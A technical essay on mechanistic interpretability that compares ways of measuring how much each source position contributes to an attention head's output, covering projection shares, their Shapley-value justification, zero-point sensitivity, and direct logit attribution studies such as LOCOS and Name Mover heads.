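Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that lengths and distances capture only part of the geometry and neglect interference between sources. They are clearly right about lengths. Suppose three sources add (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The first two cancel, so the output is exactly what the third added. Yet the first two have length shares of almost 48% each, and the third has less than 5%. In defense of lengths, setting either of the first two to zero would move the output by ten times its current length. But that describes how much the output depends on a source, and the length shares would be the same if the first two vectors had reinforced each other.

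Lengths are also not additive. In the head with three sources, the weighted vectors from sources 2 and 3 have lengths of 0.283 and 0.316, which sum to 0.599, but the sum of the two vectors has a length of 0.510. The contribution of a phrase therefore depends on whether its vectors are added before or after measuring. The length of a head's whole output has no such ambiguity, because all the cancellation between sources has already happened. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the whole output to find heads in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that write more on texts with a strong narrative.

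The objection is weaker against distances, because a source's distance to the output depends on what the other sources add. But distances do not divide the output exactly either. In the table, the three differences sum to 0.47, or 0.54 after the negative one is set to zero, while the output's length is 0.53. Dividing by the total makes the shares sum to one but does not remove the mismatch. Worse, the shares can be undefined when a source overshoots the output. If one source adds twice the output and another adds the negative of the output, both get pⱼ = 0, so the total is zero. Their projection shares are 200% and −100%.

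### Combining shares across layers

Non-negative shares are easier to interpret when one traces a contribution through several layers. Ferrando and colleagues put each layer's shares in a matrix, with one row for each position, and multiply the matrices. This multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to a later position and adds the results. If all shares are non-negative and each row sums to one, the same is true of the final matrix, so one can still read its entries as proportions.

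Signed shares would also still sum to one, but they can grow quickly. If two positions each get a share of 3 from themselves and −2 from each other, the shares after two such layers are 13 and −12. The product of two negative shares is also positive, which is hard to interpret as a contribution.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use non-negative shares to find the important connections inside a model. They calculate a distance share for every source in every head, relative to the residual stream after attention rather than the head's own output, and drop connections whose share falls below a threshold. On a standard task with GPT-2, this took 5 seconds, while a method that tests connections by intervening on them took 8 minutes. They also used it to study Llama 2.

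But multiplying shares assumes that each position's vector is a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges. In a real model, the value and output matrices transform the vectors first, so a token could supply most of a vector and still contribute little to the part that a later head uses.

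In its last step, the 2023 method calculates how much each position's vector raises or lowers the answer's logit, then uses the non-negative shares to divide that amount among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6. On grammar tests, the method did about as well overall as assigning each position's logit contribution to its own token, and better when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

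Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) extended the 2023 method to the Llama family in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They left out the original distance method because it had performed worse in earlier comparisons than methods that decompose the logit, and because its shares do not refer to any particular predicted token.

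## The case for projecting onto the output direction

Length shares credit sources whose vectors cancel each other, and distance shares do not divide the output exactly. Projection shares, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone presented at ICML 2026, avoid both problems. They count only the part of each source's weighted written vector uⱼ that lies along the head output o. The parts perpendicular to o sum to zero over all sources, so the parts along o add up to the whole output.

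In the earlier example where three sources add (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the two that cancel get projection shares of zero, and the third gets 100%.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) used the same formula earlier, in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, to measure how much each kind of component contributes to BERT's token vectors. They wrote each vector as a sum of four terms, from the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the biases. To reflect both a term's relative size and whether it points the same way as the total, they divided the inner product of the term and the total by the total's squared length. On 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, the input embedding's share fell to 4.5% by the last layer. The attention heads averaged no more than 30% at any layer, while the MLPs had 40% or more at most layers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution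 weights apply the formula within a single head, to the source positions it reads from.

### Additive shares and negative shares

The shares sum to one because inner products are linear. For the same reason, adding the vectors of a phrase's tokens and then projecting gives the same share as adding the tokens' individual shares. But this is also true of any other fixed direction that is not perpendicular to the output, if we divide by the output's component in that direction, so the shares summing to one is no reason to prefer the output's own direction.

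Of the three factors in a share, only the cosine can be negative, so it alone determines the sign. For the head with three sources from the earlier example, the factors are:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Relative length | 0.56 | 3.55 | 7.94 |
| Cosine | −0.62 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| **Projection share** | −24% | **67%** | 57% |

Source 1 has a negative share because its vector points partly against the sum of the other two. That sum has length 0.51, and adding source 1's vector reduces the length to 0.40. A negative share doesn't mean the source made the model's prediction worse, since a weaker output from this head may improve the prediction.

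### One head's output or the whole layer's

Later layers receive the outputs of a layer's heads only as a sum, O. In their main experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the whole-layer share, ⟨uⱼ, O⟩ / ‖O‖², which measures each source against this sum.

This can change the sign of a source's share. Suppose the head with three sources, which outputs (0.36, 0.17), is in the same layer as another head that outputs (−0.76, 0.03). The layer's output is then (−0.40, 0.20).

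| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total for this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the head's output | −24% | 67% | 57% | 100% |
| Share of the layer's output | 35% | −20% | −70% | −55% |

Every source's share has changed sign, although nothing inside the head is different. Source 1's contribution points against its own head's output but along the layer's output, because the second head's output is larger than the first's and points the other way. The shares of the second head's sources sum to 155%, which brings the layer's total to 100%.

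Multiplying the first row by the head's total of −55% gives 13%, −37% and −32%, which doesn't match the second row. The parts of the sources' vectors perpendicular to the head's output cancel within the head, but each can still point along or against the layer's output.

The whole-layer version lets us compare sources in different heads, which one-head shares don't allow because they sum to one even if the head writes almost nothing. However, a source's whole-layer share also depends on other heads, which may have an unrelated function. In the example, the second head reverses the sign of every share in the first head, even if only some later component uses the information the second head writes. The one-head version is better for explaining how a particular head produced its output.

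### The effect of a small increase

One justification for using the output's own direction comes from asking how the output's length depends on each source. Multiply source j's weighted written vector by 1 + t and keep everything else fixed. The output becomes o + tuⱼ, and its squared length is

‖o + tuⱼ‖² = ‖o‖² + 2t⟨uⱼ, o⟩ + t²‖uⱼ‖²

At t = 0, the output's squared length changes at a rate of 2⟨uⱼ, o⟩. Dividing by ‖o‖² gives the relative rate of change, which is twice the projection share. For small changes, the relative change in a squared length is twice the relative change in the length, so the share is the relative rate of change of the output's length. Increasing source 2's vector by 1% lengthens the output by 0.67%, and increasing source 1's by 1% shortens it by 0.24%.

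This interpretation is exact only for very small changes. Doubling source 1's vector would shorten the output by 18%, not 24%. Once the vector reached about 2.6 times its present length, increasing it further would make the output longer again.

The derivation also keeps the softmax weights fixed, whereas a head that attends more to one source must attend less to the others. Suppose source j's score rises by a small amount ε. By the softmax formula, its weight rises by εαⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and the weight of every other source k falls by εαⱼαₖ. The output then changes by εαⱼ(vⱼ − o), and its length changes, relative to what it was, by

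ε(αⱼ⟨vⱼ, o⟩ / ‖o‖² − αⱼ) = ε × (projection share of j − softmax weight of j)

The gap between a source's projection share and its weight determines how the output's length changes when the head attends to that source slightly more. The output gets longer if the share is larger than the weight and shorter if it is smaller. For source 3 the gap is 57% − 10% = 47 percentage points, so raising its score by 0.01 lengthens the output by about 0.47%. The same increase for source 1 shortens the output by about 0.94%.

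### An equal split of the interactions

A second justification treats the sources as partners who have to divide a joint result. The squared length of the output is

‖o‖² = Σⱼ‖uⱼ‖² + 2Σⱼ﹤ₖ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩

Each term ‖uⱼ‖² belongs to one source alone. Each term 2⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩ exists only because two sources are present, and is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. The projection share gives half of it to each of them, since

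⟨uⱼ, o⟩ = ‖uⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩

Game theory provides an argument for this equal split. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's payoff among its players. Players join the group one at a time, and each player's share is the average change in payoff when they join, taken over all possible orders. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares sum to the total payoff, interchangeable players get the same share, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and each player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game.

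Let the players be the source positions, and let the payoff of any group S be the squared length of the sum of its weighted written vectors. When source j joins S, the payoff changes by

‖uⱼ‖² + 2Σₖ∈S⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩

Each other source k joins before j in half of all orders, so averaging over the orders reduces the factor 2 to 1 and extends the sum to all the other sources. The average is ‖uⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩ = ⟨uⱼ, o⟩, which is source j's Shapley value. Dividing it by the total payoff ‖o‖² gives the projection share.

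With three sources there are only six orders, so one can check the result for source 1 by hand. Source 1 adds 0.0245 to the payoff in the two orders where it comes first. It changes the payoff by −0.0035 when it comes second after source 2, by −0.0735 when it comes second after source 3, and by −0.1015 in the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is −0.0385, which equals source 1's inner product with the output.

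*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the matching result for dividing the variance of a portfolio's return among its securities. The Shapley value of a security is the covariance of its return, Xⱼ, with the portfolio's return, X. Covariances follow the same algebra as inner products, so the proof is the same.

The financial version also makes negative shares easier to understand. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the example of two securities, the second of which always returns −2 times as much as the first. If the first has a variance of 1, so does the portfolio, and the Shapley values are −1 and 2. The first security's value is negative because it is a hedge that offsets part of the second's risk.

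The Shapley argument supports the equal split, but it does not show that squared length is the right payoff. If the payoff is the length itself, the Shapley values in the three-source example correspond to shares of −3%, 57% and 46%, instead of −24%, 67% and 57%. They are also much harder to compute. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues know of no exact method that runs in polynomial time in the number of players, and *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) likewise offers no closed formula. Merging several players into one also generally changes their total value when the payoff is length, but not when it is squared length.

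Other payoffs would rule out negative shares. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) discusses a game in which the payoff for a group of variables is the proportion of variance that a regression on them explains. Adding a variable never lowers this proportion in the data used for the fit, so no variable can get a negative share. This payoff measures how well a group of variables predicts an outcome. An attention head adds vectors, so the squared length of a group's sum seems closer to what "contribution" means. The argument from small increases depends less on the choice of payoff, because it gives the same shares whether one starts from the length or its square.

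### What the shares consist of in Llama-3.1-8B

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how much each of the three factors accounts for the whole-layer shares in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 32 samples of at most 512 tokens from each of two datasets, one of educational web pages and one of school maths problems. For each regression, they drew 5 million data points and fitted a line through the origin, with either one factor or the product of two as the predictor. The table gives the proportion of variance explained (R²) on held-out data for all sources after the first token.

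| Predictor | Web pages | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| **Weight × cosine** | **0.834** | **0.863** |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |

A caption in the paper's appendix describes the predictors as logarithms, but the numbers given there for web pages are identical to those in the main text, which were calculated from the factors themselves.

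The weight is by far the most useful single factor, and the cosine and length explain almost nothing without it. Adding the cosine to the weight helps much more than adding the length. One likely reason is that the weight and length are never negative, so only the cosine determines whether a share is negative. In this model the cosine averages close to zero, so both signs are common.

These results describe the factors that make up the measure but don't validate it. The shares are by definition the product of the three factors, so a regression on all three would give an R² of exactly 1 even if the shares were useless for understanding the model. Similarly, if someone defined a token's contribution as its softmax weight times its number of letters, a regression would find that the number of letters matters a great deal. The table does show that, in this model, anyone who accepts the projection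 share as the right measure can't replace it with the weight or with the length measure. To address whether it is the right measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone remove sources and observe the effect on the model's predictions.

The same caution applies to Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding that the projection shares are more concentrated than the weights. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out, and ignored the signs of the shares. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without the first token, the average entropy was 2.61 for the weights, 2.58 for the weights multiplied by length, and 2.27 for the shares, equivalent to even splits among about 14, 13 and 10 sources. They conclude that alignment with the output filters out some heavily attended sources, but multiplying the weights by almost any unrelated quantity that varies widely would also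 tend to concentrate them.

### Contributions that nearly cancel

Projection shares become very large when a head's output is much shorter than the vectors summed to produce it. Suppose two sources write along the same line and add 1 and −0.9. The output is 0.1, and the shares are 1,000% and −900%. If the second source adds −1.1 instead, the output is −0.1 and both shares change sign, to −1,000% and 1,100%. If it adds exactly −1, the output is zero and the shares are undefined.

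In a way, the large numbers are correct. Increasing the first source from 1 to 1.01 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.11, so a 1% change produces a 10% increase, as a share of 1,000% implies. An analyst can also tell from them that the output is a small difference between two large contributions, which neither the weights nor the length shares would show. But they are not proportions in the ordinary sense, and they distort averages because one text with a share of 1,000% adds as much to an average as a hundred texts with shares of 10%.

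A source's share can't exceed ‖uⱼ‖ / ‖o‖ in magnitude, so the problem arises only when the output is short compared with its parts. This happens in practice, because in many heads the first token's vector partly cancels the others, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama-3.1-8B.

The division by ‖o‖² causes the problem. The inner products stay small, at 0.1 and −0.09 in the first case, and they go to zero as the output does. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for portfolios, that if the securities hedge each other perfectly, all their Shapley values are zero. An analyst averaging over many texts can therefore average the inner products first and divide afterwards, which gives little weight to texts on which the head wrote very little. Whole-layer shares also help, unless the layer's output is also close to zero. If the layer's output is 10 in the same direction,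 the two sources get 10% and −9%.

### The choice of zero point

A more fundamental weakness is that one can change the projection shares without changing anything the model computes. Add the same vector c to every written vector of a head. The softmax weights sum to one, so the head's output changes by exactly c. Now subtract c from the output bias, the constant vector that some models add after combining the heads. The residual stream is the same as before, and so are the queries, keys and softmax weights. The model computes the same function, but the shares are different. For the head with three sources:

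| Vector added to every written vector | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −24% | 67% | 57% |
| (1, 0) | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| (10, 0) | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| (100, 0) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| (−0.72, −0.34) | 164% | −27% | −37% |

Adding (1, 0) changes source 1 from a negative contributor to the largest one. In the last row, the output is −2 times the original, so it points in the opposite direction and every share changes sign.

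As the common vector grows, the shares approach the softmax weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. To see why, write the new vector vⱼ + c as (o + c) + (vⱼ − o). The share then becomes

αⱼ⟨vⱼ + c, o + c⟩ / ‖o + c‖² = αⱼ + αⱼ⟨vⱼ − o, o + c⟩ / ‖o + c‖²

The difference vⱼ − o does not depend on c, and the magnitude of the last term is at most αⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖ / ‖o + c‖. The last term therefore shrinks to zero as c grows, leaving only αⱼ. So a head's projection shares may be close to its weights simply because its written vectors have a large component in common, which hides the differences between them.

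Length shares have the same weakness. Adding (1, 0) changes them from 21%, 37% and 42% to 40%, 31% and 29%. Of the three measures, only the softmax weights do not depend on the zero point.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) described the corresponding problem for image classifiers in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They took a network trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made a second one for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the biases of the first layer. The two networks give the same answer for every image. Measures based only on the gradient, the sensitivity of the answer to each pixel, were also identical. But multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value, a common way to measure how much each pixel contributed, gave different results. Kindermans and colleagues argue that such a shift should not affect a reliable method.

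Like the method that failed, the projection share multiplies a sensitivity by the current size of a source's vector, and that size depends on where zero is. The softmax weight is purely a sensitivity, so it passes the test. A defender of projection can reply, as proponents of length do, that contribution is not sensitivity, and that any measure of how much something added needs a starting point. That is true, but then the starting point needs a justification too.

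Researchers already use different starting points. Kobayashi and colleagues count the value bias as part of each written vector, while Mickus and colleagues collect all the biases in a separate term. The interpretability library TransformerLens has a step in its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module that moves value biases into the output bias, which generally changes the projection shares in models that have such biases.

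Models without biases, such as Llama, have an obvious zero point, since a head that writes the zero vector leaves the residual stream unchanged. But a head's written vectors can still share a component, because the residual-stream vectors it reads may share one. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine between value vectors, excluding the attention sink, of about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.4 in Gemma models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average cosine of about 0.2 between written vectors, after the output matrix, in Llama-3.1-8B.

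Even a cosine of 0.2 between written vectors can matter a lot. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a common part, with squared length 0.2, and an individual part, with squared length 0.8. The individual parts are perpendicular to each other and to the common part. If a head averages ten such vectors equally, the common part of the output still has squared length 0.2, but the individual parts together have only 0.08. The common part then accounts for about 71% of the output's squared length. Each source's projection share includes a portion of this common part, in proportion to the source's weight.

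An obvious remedy is to subtract a mean m from every written vector, list m as a separate term that belongs to no source, and calculate each source's share of the remainder, o − m. Adding the same vector to every written vector shifts m by that vector too, so the subtraction cancels it and the shares no longer depend on the biases.

Subtracting a mean changes the question, however, and the answer depends on which mean one subtracts. The plain average of the three written vectors in the example is (1.27, 0.03), which is what the head would write if it attended to all three sources equally. After subtracting it, the shares are 111%, 9% and −20%. Source 1 is now the most important, because its weight of 70% instead of a third is the main reason the output differs from that average. If one instead subtracts the mean over many texts, the shares describe how the output differs from what the head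 usually writes, which is probably more useful for studying what a head does on a particular text. The softmax-weighted mean is useless here because it is the output itself, so subtracting it leaves nothing to divide.

Subtracting a mean can also make near-cancellation worse. If a head writes almost the same vector on most texts, o − m is usually short, so the shares become large and unstable on texts where the head's output is typical.

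## Whether to use the output's own direction or the direction later layers read

Projection shares measure every source along the direction of the head's output, so an analyst can calculate them for any head on any text without first choosing a task. But they count everything the head wrote, whether or not a later layer uses it. An analyst can instead choose a readout direction d, such as the one that raises the logit of the correct answer, and measure each source by the inner product ⟨uⱼ, d⟩. These contributions sum to ⟨o, d⟩ and leave out any part of the output orthogonal to d.

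The choice of direction can change a source's contribution from positive to negative. In the three-source example, suppose later layers read only the second coordinate. The readout direction is then (0, 1), and the sources contribute 0.07, 0.20 and −0.10.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution along (1, 0) | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Contribution along (0, 1) | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
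| Share along (1, 0) | −39% | 56% | **83%** |
| Share along (0, 1) | 41% | **118%** | −59% |
| Projection share | −24% | **67%** | 57% |

Source 3 has a large positive projection share but works against the result along (0, 1), while source 1 does the reverse.

The projection share is itself an average of readout shares. Take perpendicular directions that cover the whole space, such as the two coordinate axes here, and weight a source's share along each one by the squared extent of the output in that direction. For source 3 this gives

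(0.36² × 83% + 0.17² × (−59%)) / 0.1585 = 57%

The first axis gets 82% of the weight because the output is longer in that direction. This average is the right one if later layers respond equally to all directions. If they ignore the first coordinate, most of the projection share measures something that doesn't affect the model. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which directions the model's later layers respond to.

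### Direct logit attribution

The most common readout direction is a token's vector w in the model's final matrix, which has one such vector for each token in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the inner product of w with the normalised residual-stream vector. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit splits into one term for each head, MLP and embedding. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. A head's term splits further into one term per source position, αⱼ⟨vⱼ, w⟩.

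As with BERT's layer normalisation, analysts usually fix the scale of the final normalisation at the value the model computed. They must also choose what to compare the logit with, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They can subtract the average w over the vocabulary, or use the difference between two tokens' vectors, which measures how much a head raises one token's logit relative to the other's.

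Subtracting the average from the logit can determine whether an attribution works at all. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tested AttnLRP, a method that passes a number at the output back to the input tokens, on GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100. A ranking of the tokens passed the test if deleting the most important ones first lowered the answer's probability faster than deleting the least important first. With the raw logit, AttnLRP passed on 6% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the negative logit reversed the ranking. With the average subtracted, it passed on 99%.

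Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used direct logit attribution to find heads they could control. Their prompts state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then ask for the capital of Poland. For every head in Pythia-1.4b, they projected the output onto the vectors for "London" and "Warsaw" and took the difference. They shortlisted the heads that consistently favoured one answer, then multiplied each head's value vectors by different factors. In the best case, they used a negative factor on a single head that favoured memorised answers, which raised the rate of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut memorised answers to 4%.

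The projection had identified a head with a real effect. However, Yu and colleagues chose the final head by intervening on the shortlisted ones, and the head that favoured the prompt's answer was harder to exploit. A large projection was therefore a good reason to test a head, but it poorly predicted how much changing that head would achieve.

### Heads that write against the names they read

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. A typical prompt says that Alice and Bob visited a shop and ends as Bob hands a drink to someone, so the model should continue with "Alice". Working backwards from the logits, they found several heads, which they named Name Movers, that attend to "Alice" and write in the direction that raises its logit. Other heads, the Negative Name Movers, write in the opposite direction and make the model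 less confident. Wang and colleagues speculated that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers, and describes the two kinds as similar except that the negative ones write in the direction opposite to the names they attend to. Both kinds put softmax weight on a name, but the projection onto that name's direction distinguishes them, because it is positive for Name Movers and negative for Negative Name Movers.

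Softmax weights, length shares and projection shares don't show whether a head promotes the right answer or suppresses it, because none of them uses a readout direction. Reversing every vector the head writes leaves all three unchanged. The projection shares stay the same because ⟨−uⱼ, −o⟩ = ⟨uⱼ, o⟩. Rotating all the written vectors together doesn't change them either, so projection shares describe only how the sources relate to one another within the head. A source can have a share of 100% in either kind of head.

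But the answer's direction isn't always the one that later layers read. GPT-2 small also has heads that Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the second "Bob". Their output enters the queries of the Name Movers and stops those heads from attending to "Bob". An S-Inhibition head could do this fully with an output perpendicular to the "Alice" direction, and direct logit attribution would then give it a score of zero. The right direction to project such a head's output onto is the one that affects the queries of the later heads.

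### Scoring heads by what they write from each source

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) applied direct logit attribution to single source positions to find the heads that retrieve a fact from a short passage, called the needle, within a much longer text. An earlier detector (Wu et al., 2025) credits a head if its most attended position lies in the needle and the token there matches the one the model produces. This works when the answer is a word to copy, but in the NoLiMa benchmark the model must infer the answer from what the needle means. The highest score of any head under the earlier detector drops from 0.97 on copying tasks to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

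The new method, LOCOS, starts at each step where the model produces a correct answer token y. For every source, it computes the contribution to that token's logit:

φⱼ = αⱼ⟨vⱼ, w_y⟩

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives that position a softmax weight of 0.30 but adds about zero to the "Yuki" logit, because what it writes from there is perpendicular to the "Yuki" direction. Head B gives the position a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit. Ranking the heads by weight therefore puts A first, even though B contributes more to the logit.

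LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens, the contrast is

Σ(needle) φⱼ − n/(N − n) × Σ(elsewhere) φⱼ

The factor scales the second sum down to the average contribution of a passage as long as the needle. In the paper's illustration, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit. All the other positions together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is about 4.5. Yet the needle supplies only 7% of what the head adds to the answer's logit. The contrast measures contribution per token, which helps to find heads that respond to the needle, but it does not measure the needle's share of the head's contribution.

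Finally, LOCOS averages the contrast over every step that produces an answer token, using only trials where the model's answer contains more than half of the expected words. The average can be negative.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with a fixed average vector. The softmax weights of these heads then no longer depend on the content at the query position and become roughly even, so the heads still write output but draw about equally on all positions. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000 over 800 new trials. Disabling the top 50 heads from the strongest earlier detector reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads barely changed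 it. In the other five models, disabling 50 heads also brought the score near zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077.

### How much the projection adds to the weights

Unlike the earlier detector, LOCOS uses logit contributions and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues replaced φⱼ with the softmax weight αⱼ and kept everything else the same. The table gives the ROUGE-L that remained, so a lower number means the method found heads that matter more.

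| Model and number of heads disabled | Ranked by logit contribution | Ranked by softmax weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 50 heads | **0.000** | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50 heads | **0.077** | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 20 heads | 0.369 | **0.118** |

Logit contributions also did better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two rankings were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Qwen3-8B, switching from the earlier detector to the contrast with plain weights lowered the score from 0.292 to 0.148, and adding the projection lowered it to zero. So about half the improvement on that model came from the contrast, which doesn't need a readout direction.

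An appendix to the paper shows when the two rankings should agree. If ⟨vⱼ, w_y⟩ has the same value c at every source, then φⱼ = cαⱼ, and LOCOS reduces to c times a contrast between the weight on the needle and the weight elsewhere. The shares from projection equal the softmax weights under the same condition, but with the output's own direction in place of the readout direction. Even then, two heads with identical weights can get different scores, because c can differ between heads and can be negative.

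Gema and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing this condition as the defining property of heads that copy literally. A copying head raises "Yuki" only from positions that contain "Yuki", so c is not the same at every position, and their next proof relies on this. Copying heads instead satisfy both measures because nearly all of their weight is on the one position that holds the answer.

### Whether the test is circular

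LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing. As a check, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as adding strongly to the answer's logit from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its starting value in all six models, as it did when they disabled random heads. They conclude that raising the answer's logit isn't enough, and that the contribution has to come from the needle.

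The control is weaker than this suggests, because a negative score doesn't show that a head raises the answer's logit. A head that lowers the logit through what it reads from the needle, as a Negative Name Mover would, also gets a negative score. Disabling a head by making its weights even also barely changes its output if it already reads evenly from thousands of positions, so this intervention may have left some of the negative heads almost intact. A stricter control would match the two groups by their total contribution to the answer's logit and remove their outputs entirely.

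Other tasks provide better evidence. Disabling the top heads left the models about as good as before at simple arithmetic and at recalling facts such as which country Paris is in. If those heads simply raised the logit of any correct answer, disabling them should have hurt performance on these tasks too. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to follow an object through a story. Gema and colleagues had not used either benchmark to choose the heads.

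The advantage over the earlier detector was less general. Across six models and these two benchmarks, ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, ablating the earlier detector's heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

### The direct-path assumption

Direct logit attribution treats a head's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged and without affecting later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component's direct effect as the change in the model's output when that component changes and all others keep their values. The total effect also includes whatever the change causes in later layers. Only components at the position that predicts the token can have a direct effect, because anything written at another position has to be moved there by a later head. Projection shares can be computed for a head's output at any position.

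A head's direct effect on the correct token's logit often differs from its total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaces a head's output and subtracts the change in its direct effect from the change in the logit. This difference would be zero if no later component depended on the head. On ordinary text, later components compensated for part of the loss, but the compensation was noisy.

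*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model for which the attribution is plainly misleading. Two layers later, six of the eight heads write vectors that point against this head's output, and together they remove about 91% of it. To check that these heads were reacting to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to these heads' value matrices. With that change, 91% of the first-layer head's vector remained in the residual stream after the later layer, compared with 12% normally.

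Direct logit attribution still assigns a contribution to the erased head. When the text is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head appears to raise the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head was not using the sentence about the cupboard. Four other heads with large attributions lost them when given unrelated text, as expected. This result comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

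Projection shares have the same problem, because they would divide the head's output among its sources exactly as if the later heads had not erased it. But a readout direction makes it easier to mistake a contribution for an effect on the answer, because the contribution is measured in logits.

Gema and colleagues tested their own scores for errors of this kind. They first used a tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map at each layer to predict the model's final logits from the residual stream. The highest-scoring heads in Gemma-3-27B were still in layers 35 to 60, apart from two new ones in layer 11. A linear map can correct for later layers that rescale or redirect a vector, but not for an MLP that computes something new from it.

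The correction did not fully explain why softmax weights had done better on Gemma-3-27B. With many heads disabled, the corrected ranking did almost as well as the weights, but with few heads disabled, the uncorrected ranking was better than both. Gema and colleagues conclude that in this model, where the heads attend carries causal information that none of their projection-based rankings captures consistently.

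Their second check included every later effect of a head's output. They ran the model with the needle removed or scrambled, inserted one head's output from a normal run, and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose relative to its strongest competitor. Most of the ten best heads by each method were in upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This overlap is more than chance would produce, but it is small enough that a large logit contribution is weak evidence that a particular head matters by itself.

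For Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also selected heads in the first layer, but the second check did not. These heads could be misleading in the same way as the head that Janiak and colleagues found, or they could matter only together with other heads that take over when one is missing. Gema and colleagues could not tell which. They treat the top heads as collectively important, which they had tested by disabling all of them at once.

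### Carrying the readout direction back through the model

One can calculate which direction matters at each layer instead of learning a correction. If one holds every softmax weight, MLP activation and normalisation scale at the value the model computed, the later layers become linear, and one can pass the answer's vector w backwards through them. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call the result the effective target. It differs between layers and between positions. Its inner product with a source's weighted written vector gives a contribution that includes effects through later layers.

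Jantsch and colleagues also carry the target through the queries and keys, since a head can matter by changing where later heads attend. This part is an approximation because the softmax isn't linear, and the method combines the query, key and value paths in fixed proportions. The resulting direction suits the model better than w alone, but it depends on the approximation and the chosen proportions.

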